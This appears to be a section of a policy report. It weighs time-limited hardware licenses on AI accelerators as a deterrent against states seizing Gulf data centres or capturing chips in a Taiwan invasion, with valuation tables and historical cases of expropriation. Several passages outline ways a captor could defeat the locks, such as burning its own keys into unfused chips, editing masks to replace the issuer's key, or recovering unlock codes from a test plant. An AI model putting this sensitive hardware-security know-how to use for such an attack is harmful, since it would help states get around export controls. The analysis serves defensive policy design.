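A rent of $1.50 is now far too low. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists the median advertised price of a B300, a newer relative of the B200, in November 2026 as $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 with capacity reserved in advance. Another index, quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, put the B300 at $7.19, up from $4.55 a year earlier.

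The reserved price is the best guide because nobody could rent out half a million chips by the hour at the on-demand rate. At $5.02, v is $22.0 billion. If d stays at 0.3, the chips are worth $73.3 billion to the state without a license, $20.5 billion with thirty days left and $37.7 billion with a year left. The license reduces these values by the same percentages as before, because each value is proportional to v. But at $5.02, a state that seized a campus with thirty days left on its license could expect nearly as much as it would from an unlicensed campus at $1.50.

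Even $5.02 may be too high. The index in The Business Times fell 7 percent within weeks when Asian data centers that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their capacity to Americans, and a state that put 500,000 chips on the market would push rents down much further. The campus might also hold only 350,000 chips, if its density matched that of G42's first American approval (35,000 chips for about 100 megawatts). Every figure would then be 30 percent lower.

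The cost of hardware provides another check on the campus's value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In Epoch's later model, the cost spread over the equipment's life, plus running costs, comes to $8.5 billion a year, or $1.94 an hour for each of 500,000 chips. Current rents are more than twice that because chips are scarce. A state might value a seized campus at $73.3 billion if Washington had cut it off from buying the hardware, but not if it could still buy it.

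The rate of decline, d, is harder to estimate than the rent, because the price history of Nvidia's older H100 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* supports quite different values. The H100's composite price fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, which makes d about 0.5. Contract prices fell more slowly until October 2025, which makes d about 0.28, and then rose by some 40 percent in six months.

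Rents for AI chips rose in 2026, even for old ones. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, published figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* that show B200 rents up 120 percent since January, H100 rents up 35 percent, and six-year-old A100s costing more than at the start of the year. Not all forecasters had expected this. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* had argued, when H100 rents were 70 percent below their peak, that old chips would become uneconomical to run once much more efficient ones competed for the same electricity.

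The argument about electricity also applies less to a state that can't buy new chips. It has no better chips to power, so it would keep running the old ones after a commercial owner would have scrapped them. Its d could therefore be lower than the market rate, unless it wants the chips to keep up with rivals who have new ones.

With d at 0.15, the state would keep 33 percent of the prize under a thirty-day license, and with d at 0.5 it would keep 23 percent. The shape of the decline also matters. An analyst in RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* expects prices to hold until supply catches up with demand around 2028, after which older chips would earn little more than their running costs. If that means two more years at today's rents and no profit afterward, the chips are worth $44 billion without a license and $6.2 billion with thirty days left. The lock is more effective in this case because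 it stops the state from using the chips for most of the profitable period. A one-year license does worse, leaving the state with $26.4 billion.

### Which guesses matter most

The table gives the prize in billions of dollars for a campus with thirty days left on its licenses, assuming $5.02 an hour, d = 0.3 and f = 0.8.

| Chance of breaking the lock | Break after 6 months | After 18 months | After 36 months |
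|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 50 percent | 27.0 | 20.5 | 13.7 |
| 90 percent | 47.2 | 35.4 | 23.2 |

The state's gain depends more on whether it can break the lock than on how long the break takes. If a break would take eighteen months, raising its probability p from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the gain by more than six. With p at 50 percent, shortening the break time from three years to six months only doubles the gain. Halving p reduces the value of a possible break as much as adding 2.3 years to the break time. A designer who has to choose should therefore prefer a lock that the state may never break to one that it will certainly break after a long delay.

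The formula overstates the lock's protection in one respect. It treats the attack as a single attempt that succeeds on a known date or never, but engineers who fail after eighteen months will probably keep trying. If each further eighteen months of work gave them another 50% chance of success, the prize would be about $29 billion instead of $20.5 billion.

An average also leaves out the risk. With even odds of a break after eighteen months, the state ends up with either $1.8 billion or $39.2 billion. A ruler who would have to explain an idle campus and a ruined alliance may give the lower outcome more weight than the average does. But deterrence depends on the ruler's own estimate of p, and engineers who want funding may tell him that p is high.

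The issuer cannot directly control p once the chips are in place, but it does choose the license term. Lengthening the term from thirty days to a year adds $17.2 billion to what the state would gain by seizing the campus. That is more than the state would gain by shortening the break time from three years to six months at even odds.

### What the license adds to other losses

A state that seized a campus would incur other losses whether or not the chips had licenses. A license changes the decision only if those losses are larger than the state's gain from seizing a campus with licensed chips, here $20.5 billion, and smaller than its gain if the chips were unlicensed, here $73.3 billion. If the losses were smaller, the state would seize the campus despite the license, and if they were larger, it would hold back even without one.

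Losing access to repairs and spare parts would reduce the state's gain much less than expiring licenses would. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and the state could not replace them, d would in effect rise from 0.3 to 0.35. The value of seizing a campus whose chips need no license would then fall by about $10 billion, compared with the $53 billion reduction from licensing.

The Emirati side would lose more from stopped shipments. G42's reported share of the Emirati quota was 100,000 chips a year. A year's chips would earn $14.7 billion over their lives at current rents, and would cost $8.8 billion to buy and house at Epoch's costs. Each year without deliveries would therefore lose the Emirati side about $5.9 billion, before running costs. These losses would exceed the gain from seizing a licensed campus after three and a half years, and the gain from seizing an unlicensed one after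 twelve and a half. A state that expected Washington to allow shipments again after five years might therefore seize an unlicensed campus but not a licensed one.

That comparison assumes the state has no other supplier. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls China a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, though with less advanced technology. But China has few chips to spare. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, from Tom's Hardware, puts Chinese supply in 2026 at no more than 3.5 million chips, against demand well above 5 million.

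The same shortage makes resale attractive. According to Tom's Hardware, a rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. A state could profit greatly by selling seized chips that need no license. A license requirement should make resale much less attractive, because the buyer would need to break the lock as well.

Sanctions could cost the UAE much more, since Washington could freeze Emirati assets in the United States. If the UAE expected to lose $20.5 billion of those assets permanently, the loss would cancel out its gain from seizing a campus whose chips had expiring licenses. Without the licenses, the expected loss would have to be $73.3 billion. The loss of American protection is hard to value in dollars, but it would probably be greater still for a country that Iran has attacked this year.

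So a license adds little deterrence as long as a Gulf ruler believes that Washington would react strongly. It adds most when he expects a mild reaction, perhaps because the punishment would also hurt American companies. If relations have already collapsed, the other losses have largely happened and can't deter anyone. The license then has to provide nearly all the deterrence, and a prize of $20.5 billion could still tempt a state. Only the strong locks in the top row of the table reduce the prize to an amount that a state might not fight over.

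### When states expropriate

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, gives the usual explanation of why host countries turn against foreign investors. Before a foreign company builds a mine, the host needs its money and skill, so the company can insist on good terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it. The host has learned how to run it and can demand higher taxes, a share of the ownership or full ownership. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

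AI campuses fit the first half of the story well, because each completed hall adds to the host's leverage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research institute, says in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025) that the Gulf states also have leverage, even though the United States controls key parts of the supply chain.

But chips age much faster than mines. If a country received 500,000 chips a year and each batch lost value at a rate of 0.3, the stock after five years would be worth only three years' new deliveries, and it would never be worth more than about 3.9 years' deliveries. The host therefore always has a good reason to want the next shipment, so the company's position weakens more slowly. An expiring license slows this further, because the host also needs the company's side every month to run the chips it already has.

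Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) that governments between 1960 and 2006 were more likely to nationalize oil when prices were high and political institutions were weak. If chips resemble oil in this respect, unprotected accelerators abroad would be at greater risk of seizure in a year when rents double. High rents also raise the value a state could still get from seizing chips with expiring licenses, despite the lock.

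Open confiscation has also become less common. Stephen Kobrin's *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984) found that seizures in developing countries fell sharply after the mid-1970s, and linked the fall to governments' growing ability to control foreign companies through taxes and regulation. The Gulf's oil history is closer to forced purchase than to confiscation. Saudi Arabia acquired a quarter of Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent the next year and completed the takeover by 1980. It compensated the owners.

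A campus could go the same way. The host state might force the owner to sell it a majority share at a low price. It could then keep the American engineers on contract and continue to request license renewals, and to the issuer it would look like an ordinary commercial customer. A license helps against this only if it was written to end the right to renewal after a forced sale, and if someone is willing to call the sale forced.

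### Choosing the moment

With thirty-day licenses, a state that seizes the campus just after a renewal gets thirty days of use instead of the fifteen it could expect on a random date. The extra fifteen days are worth about $0.9 billion at current rents. With one-year licenses, the same timing is worth $8.8 billion.

The issuer can remove this advantage by staggering the renewals, so that a thirtieth of the chips need a new license each day. The average chip would then have fifteen days left whenever the state seized the campus, and a training job that needed the entire campus would start losing chips on the first day. Staggering adds little expense, but it fails if the owner stores unused licenses on the site.

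The state would gain more from preparing in advance than from timing the seizure around license expiry. If its engineers did a year's work on identical chips beforehand, the break time would fall from eighteen months to six, and at even odds the value of the seizure would rise by $6.5 billion. The best time to seize a campus is also soon after a large shipment of new chips, when no further shipment is likely. The owner can't remove that advantage by staggering license expiry dates, but it can bring in a large order in smaller batches.

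### Seizing chips to bargain with

The formula values chips by the computing they do, but a state may want to hold them for ransom. If the owner could replace the chips for $30 billion, it would pay no more than that to get them back. If the chips needed no license, the state would refuse that offer, because using them would be worth $73.3 billion to it. With an expiring license, they are worth only $20.5 billion to the state, so both sides would gain from any ransom between $20.5 billion and $30 billion.

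So a license could help the owner recover the chips but also give the state a reason to take them for ransom. In this example, the state might get up to $30 billion in ransom, 50% more than it could expect from trying to break the lock. The owner would also lose about $1.8 billion a month in rent while it negotiated, and in a shortage it might wait a long time for replacements.

CSIS says Washington relies on the Gulf for room to expand AI quickly, while the Gulf relies on American technology. A government that held a large campus might therefore demand something other than money, such as weapons, a defense commitment or an end to sanctions on a friendly state. Changing p or b would not change the value of such concessions. An owner or a government can reduce the temptation to seize a campus by having enough computing elsewhere to do without it, which depends on where companies build rather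 than on what they put in the chips.

### Whether the issuer would refuse

All the figures so far assume that the issuer stops renewing the licenses. If the state thinks there is a probability q that the issuer will give in and keep renewing them, the expected value of the campus to the state is q times $73.3 billion plus (1 − q) times $20.5 billion. At a one-in-four chance, that is $33.7 billion.

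Each ten-percentage-point increase in q, the chance that the issuer renews the licenses, adds $5.3 billion to the state's expected gain, while the same increase in the chance of breaking the lock adds only $3.7 billion. The issuer's resolve matters more, point for point, than the strength of the lock because a renewal immediately restores every chip to full speed, while a break comes late and recovers only part of the performance.

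An issuer has good reasons to renew licenses even after a seizure. A large campus may serve hospitals, banks and companies in many countries, and these customers took no part in the seizure. But if the issuer renewed the licenses of some chips for the hospitals' sake, the state could move its own work to those chips.

Customers who were cut off would also struggle to find other machines in the present shortage. In early November, Sarı could confirm available capacity for only 10 percent of B300 listings and 15 percent of B200 listings. These listings are catalog entries, many of unknown status, so the percentages don't show what share of chips was idle.

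A longer license would give customers more time to copy their data and leave, but by the formula, the state would gain about $1.8 billion of computing for each added month. Customers would do better to arrange a second site beforehand, and the issuer could require this of anyone who runs essential services on a licensed campus. The issuer could also publish the conditions under which it will refuse renewal, so that officials who gave in and renewed would be breaking a public promise.

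Requiring several parties to all sign has a similar effect, because the state would have to win over every one of them. If each of three parties had a 50 percent chance of giving in, and they decided independently, q would be 12.5 percent. In practice, allies would not decide independently, since the same hostages or oil shortage would weigh on all of them. The arrangement also lets any one party shut down an innocent owner, which makes the next problem worse.

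### Whether a license could provoke a seizure

A host government that fears a cutoff may seize the campus before it happens. Suppose the government and the host country's companies lawfully use a fifth of the campus and expect $14.7 billion of value from that use. If the government trusts the issuer to keep renewing the licenses, it gives up this value by seizing the campus. Its gain is then only $5.8 billion, and other losses of $6 billion would be enough to stop it. If the government is certain the issuer will cut it off anyway, it gives up nothing by seizing the campus. It gains the full $20.5 billion, and only losses above that amount would stop it.

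Distrust therefore undoes only part of the license's effect. Without a license on the chips, the government could have kept its fifth without worry, and seizing the rest would have gained it $58.6 billion. By this estimate, a license makes seizure more attractive than no license would only if the host is sure of a cutoff and believes it can recover more than 80 percent of the campus's value despite the lock. That describes a state with a stolen signing key or a tested method of attack. Any other host that seized the chips would trigger the cutoff it feared.

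States sometimes seize territory to replace a supply they have lost. After the United States stopped exporting oil to Japan in 1941, Japan's reserve was shrinking, and it went to war to take the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Seizing a campus would not give a state the new chip licenses it would need, because the issuer keeps the signing key in another country.

A frightened host is more likely to respond in slower ways. It can pay its engineers to study the lock, demand a large store of licenses on its own soil, or buy inferior chips that nobody can switch off. The first two would increase what it could gain from a seizure if relations later break down. At current rents, a six-month store of licenses would raise that gain from $20.5 billion to $28.9 billion, and the host could ask for the store citing reliability as the reason.

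## A war over Taiwan: factories, finished chips and running clusters

The Gulf campuses hold installed chips. An army that invaded Taiwan could capture those as well as chips at every stage before installation, and the factories that make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures Nvidia's accelerators, produces around 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. An expiring license on an accelerator does not protect the factory, and how well it protects the accelerator depends on how far along in production the chip was when the army arrived.

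### Machines that the maker may be able to switch off

TSMC prints its finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which cost more than €200 million each. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported (in an article republished by TechCentral) that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable these machines if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that ASML could force a shutoff remotely as part of its regular servicing and updates, and that it had reassured the Dutch government about this. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

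Neither company seems to have confirmed the shutoff since. In 2026 ASML said more about how it monitors the machines, because the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suspected that one had reached China. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, quotes a company document that lists 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. According to the document, ASML can detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and customers can't move a machine without its help. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* also reports that ASML monitors the machines online. A remote shutoff would need such a connection, but detecting that a machine has gone offline doesn't let ASML stop it.

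If the shutoff depends on the connection, ASML would have to use it before the invader cut the cables, perhaps on the first day of a war that Taiwan might still win. A false alarm would halt most of the world's production of advanced chips. An expiring license on the machines would remove the need for a signal, but TSMC could lose production in peacetime if a renewal failed. The license might also add little protection, because Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself, so the machines would probably last longer if its engineers stayed and cooperated with the invader.

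### What a captured factory would lack

A chip factory needs more than ASML's machines. The Council on Foreign Relations points to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, American companies whose tools deposit very thin layers of material or find nanometer-scale defects. Factories also use up special chemicals, including light-sensitive coatings that come mostly from Japan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing* reports his reasoning that the plants would fail once they lost their real-time connections with the outside world.

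Taiwan's economy ministry and outside experts also expect a war to paralyze the plants within a short time, even without bombing, because foreign materials would stop arriving and the electricity would become unstable, according to 愛傳媒's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a Taiwanese report. The ministry is more confident about peacetime. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that the ministry called the supply chain resilient after Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned in July 2026 that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy.

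Russia's airlines kept flying for years without support from aircraft manufacturers, but a chip factory can't delay maintenance for nearly as long. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains that EUV machines must keep thousands of interdependent processes within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom. Small deviations in temperature, vibration or alignment ruin part of the output, so a factory whose machines drift out of tolerance soon produces mostly defective chips.

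Most predictions about captured factories come from people who want Beijing to believe that an invasion wouldn't be worthwhile, and none specifies how many weeks the factories could keep running. A peacetime test may be coming. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) reports that Washington is pressing the Netherlands to end nearly all of ASML's sales and servicing in China, which involve older deep ultraviolet machines. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to adopt American rules on chipmaking equipment. If the servicing stopped and Chinese factories still ran well for several years, the argument that captured factories would depend on foreign servicing would look weaker. China has also begun making its own deep ultraviolet machines, with five planned for 2026 and twenty for 2027. They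 could eventually support older production lines, but they can't replace extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

A conqueror might also persuade the suppliers to stay. 愛傳媒 quotes a Beijing-linked social media account, 湖畔看局, which proposes that after unification TSMC should keep its managerial independence and get firm property protections. Foreign governments would then have to decide whether to cut off a company whose chips their own industries badly needed.

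### Unfinished wafers and bare chips

A factory prints many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The process has hundreds of steps and takes roughly three months for an advanced design. An unfinished wafer is worth almost nothing away from the production line where it was started. After the last step, technicians test the chips, cut them apart and package them. Accelerators also need stacks of fast memory, which come mostly from South Korea. An army that captured finished wafers would therefore have to find the memory and a working packaging plant.

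It might also find chips without any lock, because manufacturers install the security features in stages. A chip usually receives its device key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity, during manufacturing. Edgeless Systems, a security software company, says that every H100 has a unique private key burned into its fuses at production, and that Nvidia certifies the matching public key. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, written for an open design of security hardware, has the tester write some secret codes into a chip between rounds of wafer testing. The guide lets each company choose when in production to carry out the whole sequence.

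With Petrie's firmware design, chips captured before their fuses are burned could be more useful to an army than finished ones. If the fuses determine whose signed firmware the chip trusts, the captor can burn in its own key and load firmware without the license check. The chipmaker can prevent this by building its public key into the circuit. Petrie's security blocks have the issuer's public key in their wiring, so the lock is in place as soon as the factory finishes the wafer.

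A chipmaker can also make raw chips useless until someone unlocks them. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, describes a raw chip that can do nothing except accept an unlock code. The maker can lock the chip again for transport, which prevents root secrets from being stored on it. However, the code that unlocks a raw chip is the same for every device. An army that captured a test plant might find the code in the equipment there, unless the chipmaker kept it on a server abroad. Elsewhere, the documentation assumes that the foundry doesn't collude with the company that packages and tests the chips, but an occupying army could control both.

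The issuer must be able to stop trusting a captured plant. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes an attack in which someone in a test facility copies a new chip's identity number during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. Nvidia's documentation for some of its network equipment describes a separate certifying authority for each manufacturing facility. If the company did the same for accelerators, it could reject every chip that a captured plant certified after the invasion without affecting chips from other plants.

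A chipmaker could also make part of each accelerator outside Taiwan. *COMA* (2019) describes packages that combine a chip from an untrusted foundry with one from a trusted foundry, which can use older technology. All communication with the untrusted chip passes through the trusted one. If an American factory made the chip that checks licenses, and a plant outside Taiwan joined it to the main chip, an army in Taiwan would capture accelerators without an essential part. The army could try to build a substitute for the missing chip, so the main chip would also have to verify that the license chip was genuine. This design would require companies to move packaging out of Taiwan.

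### Finished accelerators in storage

Tested accelerators are the most useful thing for an army to capture, because they need only servers, power and cooling to run. There seems to be no public count of how many are in Taiwanese warehouses and server plants at any time. If Taiwan made five million accelerators a year and four weeks' output was waiting for assembly or shipment, an army would find about 385,000.

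These chips can have the strongest protection an expiring license offers, because the issuer can ship them without a starting license. The remaining term is then zero, so a captor cannot compute with them unless it breaks the lock. The owner loses almost nothing, since chips in a crate are not in use.

Server makers have to run the accelerators to test them, so the issuer would need to grant small allowances. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a two-day test takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> cycles, roughly a quarter of the allowance in Petrie's sample license. Unplugging the machine would erase any unused allowance, provided the server maker had no spare licenses. The issuer would send the first full license only after a customer confirmed that the chips had arrived.

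At the rents in the worked example, 385,000 accelerators that needed no license would be worth about $56 billion to a state that used them for their whole lives. If the server plants had already loaded one-year licenses, and the captor had an even chance of breaking the lock after eighteen months, the stock would be worth about $29 billion. With the same odds but no starting license, it would be worth about $14 billion. Thirty-day starting licenses would add only $1.4 billion to that, but leaving them out also lets the issuer refuse to license the chips without hurting customers, because no hospital or bank yet depends on chips in a warehouse.

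### Clusters already running in Taiwan

The clusters in Taiwan are small by comparison. In October 2024 Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced one in the southern city of Kaohsiung with 4,608 GPUs. In May 2025 they announced a larger project with 10,000 Blackwell chips. It is unclear how much of this was running by December 2026. Even 10,000 chips would be only 2 percent of the number in the worked example's one-gigawatt campus.

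A license would protect a running cluster less well than chips in storage, because the cluster's license would still have time left when the army arrived, unless a power cut or the departing operators had erased that time.

A blockade could instead leave Taiwan unable to use chips it still held. If Chinese ships and aircraft isolated the island for three months without landing, Taiwan's government and army might want every accelerator they had, and thirty-day licenses would run out twice before the blockade ended. License files are small enough to send by satellite, so renewals could still arrive if undersea cables were cut, but the issuer would have to be sure that each request came from the lawful operator. Taiwan could keep a reserve of licenses for a siege, but an invader might capture it.

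### Designs and masks

An army in TSMC's offices might also find chip layout files and masks, the patterned plates used to project the layout onto wafers. *COMA* warns that a foundry with the layout file could work out the circuit "with minimal effort" and copy or alter it. A captor could make new accelerators without the lock this way.

Petrie's firmware design wouldn't hinder this, since the captor could manufacture the original circuit and install its own firmware. Petrie's security blocks would hinder it only a little, because engineers with the layout can change every copy of a block by editing a file. They could leave the blocks in place and replace the issuer's public key in the wiring with their own, possibly by changing only a few masks, and then sign as many licenses as they liked. That might take months of design and checking, followed by about three months to make the wafers.

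The captor would struggle to find a factory to make the chips. If TSMC's plants had stopped, the masks would be of little use, because a layout for one company's process doesn't work on another's. According to Gilli and colleagues, there is no alternative to ASML's EUV machines for chips at five nanometers and below, which include Nvidia's recent accelerators. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made seven-nanometer chips with deep ultraviolet machines by printing several patterns on the same wafer, but this is costly and produces more defective chips. Chinese engineers would have to redesign an American accelerator for that process, which would probably take more than a year. By then they might prefer to build more of Huawei's chips.

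### Why China would be the hardest attacker

The Gulf states would have to hire or borrow most of the experts needed to break a chip lock. China already has chip designers, factories, test plants and laboratories for examining circuits. Years before a war, it could start working on smuggled accelerators of the same model as those it would seize, so most of the break time might have passed by the day of the invasion. After the invasion, it would also control plants that had tested and packaged those chips, and perhaps some of the staff who did the work.

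Gilli and colleagues cite a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype EUV machine by studying older ones. They doubt that physical access to a machine can supply the experience, suppliers and maintenance needed to build and run competitive ones. Their doubt is less reassuring about firmware locks, because an attacker may need to find only one flaw, while copying an EUV machine requires getting thousands of things right.

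If China had a 90 percent chance of breaking the lock six months after the invasion, the captured stock would be worth about $35 billion to it, even without starting licenses. A better lock would lower that figure, and so would keeping less stock in Taiwan. Companies could ship finished accelerators weekly instead of monthly, or assemble more of their servers elsewhere. If 385,000 chips are four weeks' output, weekly shipments would leave fewer than 100,000 to capture.

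### The "broken nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed a much more drastic way to make Taiwan's chip industry worthless to an invader. They argued that the United States could probably no longer stop China from conquering Taiwan, and that Taiwan and the United States should instead threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. An automatic mechanism might carry out the threat once someone had confirmed the invasion, so that Beijing couldn't hope for a change of mind. Taiwan's allies would also plan to evacuate its chip engineers. As a precedent, McKinney and Harris cited Sweden's threat to wreck its own iron ore mines if Nazi Germany attacked.

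They called this deterrence by punishment, because China would lose a supply of chips it already used as well as a prize it hoped to gain. In 2020 China made only 6 percent of the semiconductors it used. They expected the loss of TSMC to immobilize China's high-tech industries during a war and damage its economy for years. They didn't think any single threat would be enough, so they added plans for sanctions, guerrilla resistance and reassurance that the United States would not support Taiwan's formal independence.

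Expiring licenses would also work automatically, and the issuer could restore the chips if Taiwan drove the invader out. But the threat would be far milder, because lapsed licenses would deny China some accelerators that it didn't have before the war but wouldn't stop the supply of chips for Chinese phones, cars and factories.

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of blowing up the factories. After Bloomberg reported an American plan to evacuate engineers and destroy the plants in a worst case, Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators in October 2022 that nobody needed to destroy them. Taiwan News quotes him as saying that even if China owned TSMC, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg". The next year an American congressman, Seth Moulton, suggested warning China that the United States would blow up TSMC. Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng,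 answered that its forces would not tolerate the destruction of Taiwanese facilities, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan's Defense Minister pledges to provide defence to TSMC from US threats*.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would weaken Taiwan's defense, because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and that an embargo on chips for China would work better. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that talk of destroying TSMC helps Chinese propagandists portray the United States as an untrustworthy partner. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that a war would destroy the company anyway, along with everything else.

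If Chen and Liu are right that the factories would stop by themselves, a threat to bomb them adds little. The threat would matter more if a conqueror could keep the suppliers or replace them within a few years. The case for licenses on accelerators doesn't depend on this dispute, because a finished chip keeps working without ASML or TSMC.

### Whether chips would affect Beijing's decision

The Council on Foreign Relations also argues that China's wish to control Taiwan predates the semiconductor industry and has little to do with chips. It says Beijing would want the island just as much if Taiwan were a poor farming society. A government that chose war would already have accepted the economic damage, so the risk of ruining Taiwan's factories would not deter it, and the chance to capture them would add little incentive.

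Even without licenses, the hypothetical stock of captured accelerators would be worth $56 billion, about 0.3 percent of China's annual economic output. No government would start a war for that, or call one off because the chips were locked. McKinney and Harris would reply that Chinese leaders also care about growth and stability at home and can weigh those goals against unification. Those concerns might make the loss of TSMC's output a deterrent, but they hardly apply to a few hundred thousand accelerators.

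Expiring licenses could still affect what China's army did after landing, because it would have less reason to rush soldiers to a warehouse if the chips there were locked. If Taiwan lost, the licenses might also delay China's use of the captured chips at a time when neither side could easily get more. For Taiwan, the licenses could limit the damage from an invasion but would do little to prevent one.

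### Dearer chips everywhere else

A war could make accelerators in other countries more tempting to seize, whoever won. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* cites a 2022 Semiconductor Industry Association report that forecast an 11 percent fall in American economic output if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. New factories are expanding American capacity by roughly half, but the United States would still account for only about 10 percent of world production in 2030. TSMC also has plants in Japan and Germany, but Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, said in TRT World's *Taiwan plans to keep 'most advanced' chip production on home soil* that the island would try to keep the most advanced technology at home.

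Existing accelerators would rise in price because few new ones would be arriving, and they would lose value more slowly. If rents doubled from their late-2026 level and then fell at half the rate assumed in the worked example, a one-gigawatt campus without licenses would be worth $293 billion to a state that seized it, up from $73 billion. A campus of the same size with the same lock and thirty days left on its licenses would be worth $97 billion. A state could then expect to gain more from seizing a licensed campus than from seizing an unlicensed one before the war.

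Some of the other deterrents would weaken at the same time. If chip shipments had stopped, Washington could no longer discourage a Gulf government from seizing a data center by threatening to withhold the next one. American forces might be busy in the Pacific. An owner who couldn't buy replacements would pay a much larger ransom, and an issuer would face more pressure to renew the licenses.

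## Why host countries object, and what could be offered to them

An owner can install licensed accelerators abroad only if the host state allows it, and many governments would rather not depend on computing that a foreigner can shut off. In the best-documented dispute over this issue, the chip's maker denied that the alleged shutdown function existed.

### China's complaint about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower accelerator, to meet American export rules for China. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control. The regulator gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting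 them down remotely was mature (TRT World, 2025).

The regulator's first ground was true, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. On the second, it did not name any experts or point to any part of the H20. Even if the technology was ready for use, that would not show that the H20 contained it, and no public test seems to have found a shutdown function in the chip.

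Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). Within a week the company published a longer answer by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's user controls those.

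*Superintelligence Strategy* had used the phone comparison to support periodic authorization. The comparison fits a foreign-owned campus better than Reber allows, since the owner would request the license, but it fits poorly if the host has bought its own chips and would be in the position of Reber's driver.

Reber mainly attacks controls that someone can trigger remotely without the user's knowledge. An expiring license would be written into the contract and would take effect by lapsing, without a remote command. But he also objects to any control that a chipmaker hardwires beyond the user's reach, which is relevant to Petrie's firmware design because it needs the chipmaker's signature. In December 2025 Nvidia repeated that no feature let it or a remote actor disable a GPU, in a statement that Wccftech credits to Reuters. That month it also described its new monitoring software as "opt-in",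 but within a year it was requiring some overseas cloud providers to use it. Adding a shutdown function would be a much larger reversal, because foreign customers can point to Nvidia's written denial that one exists.

Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip never recovered after the US government blocked it in 2025. Crouse (2025), in *Huang ‘Disappointed’ as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips*, reports that President Trump agreed in August to let Nvidia sell it again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But the Chinese government effectively halted the sales at about the same time, and in September a Chinese regulator barred some large companies from buying another Nvidia chip made for China. On Nvidia's third-quarter earnings call, its finance chief put H20 sales at only about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export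 Pivot?* (2025).

Much the same happened with the H200, a far stronger chip that Trump cleared for approved Chinese customers in December 2025. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, at around $27,000 each, when customs officers told shipping agents in January that the chips could not enter China. By November 2026, some 600,000 chips, worth about $16 billion at the January price, were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips to China without explaining why.

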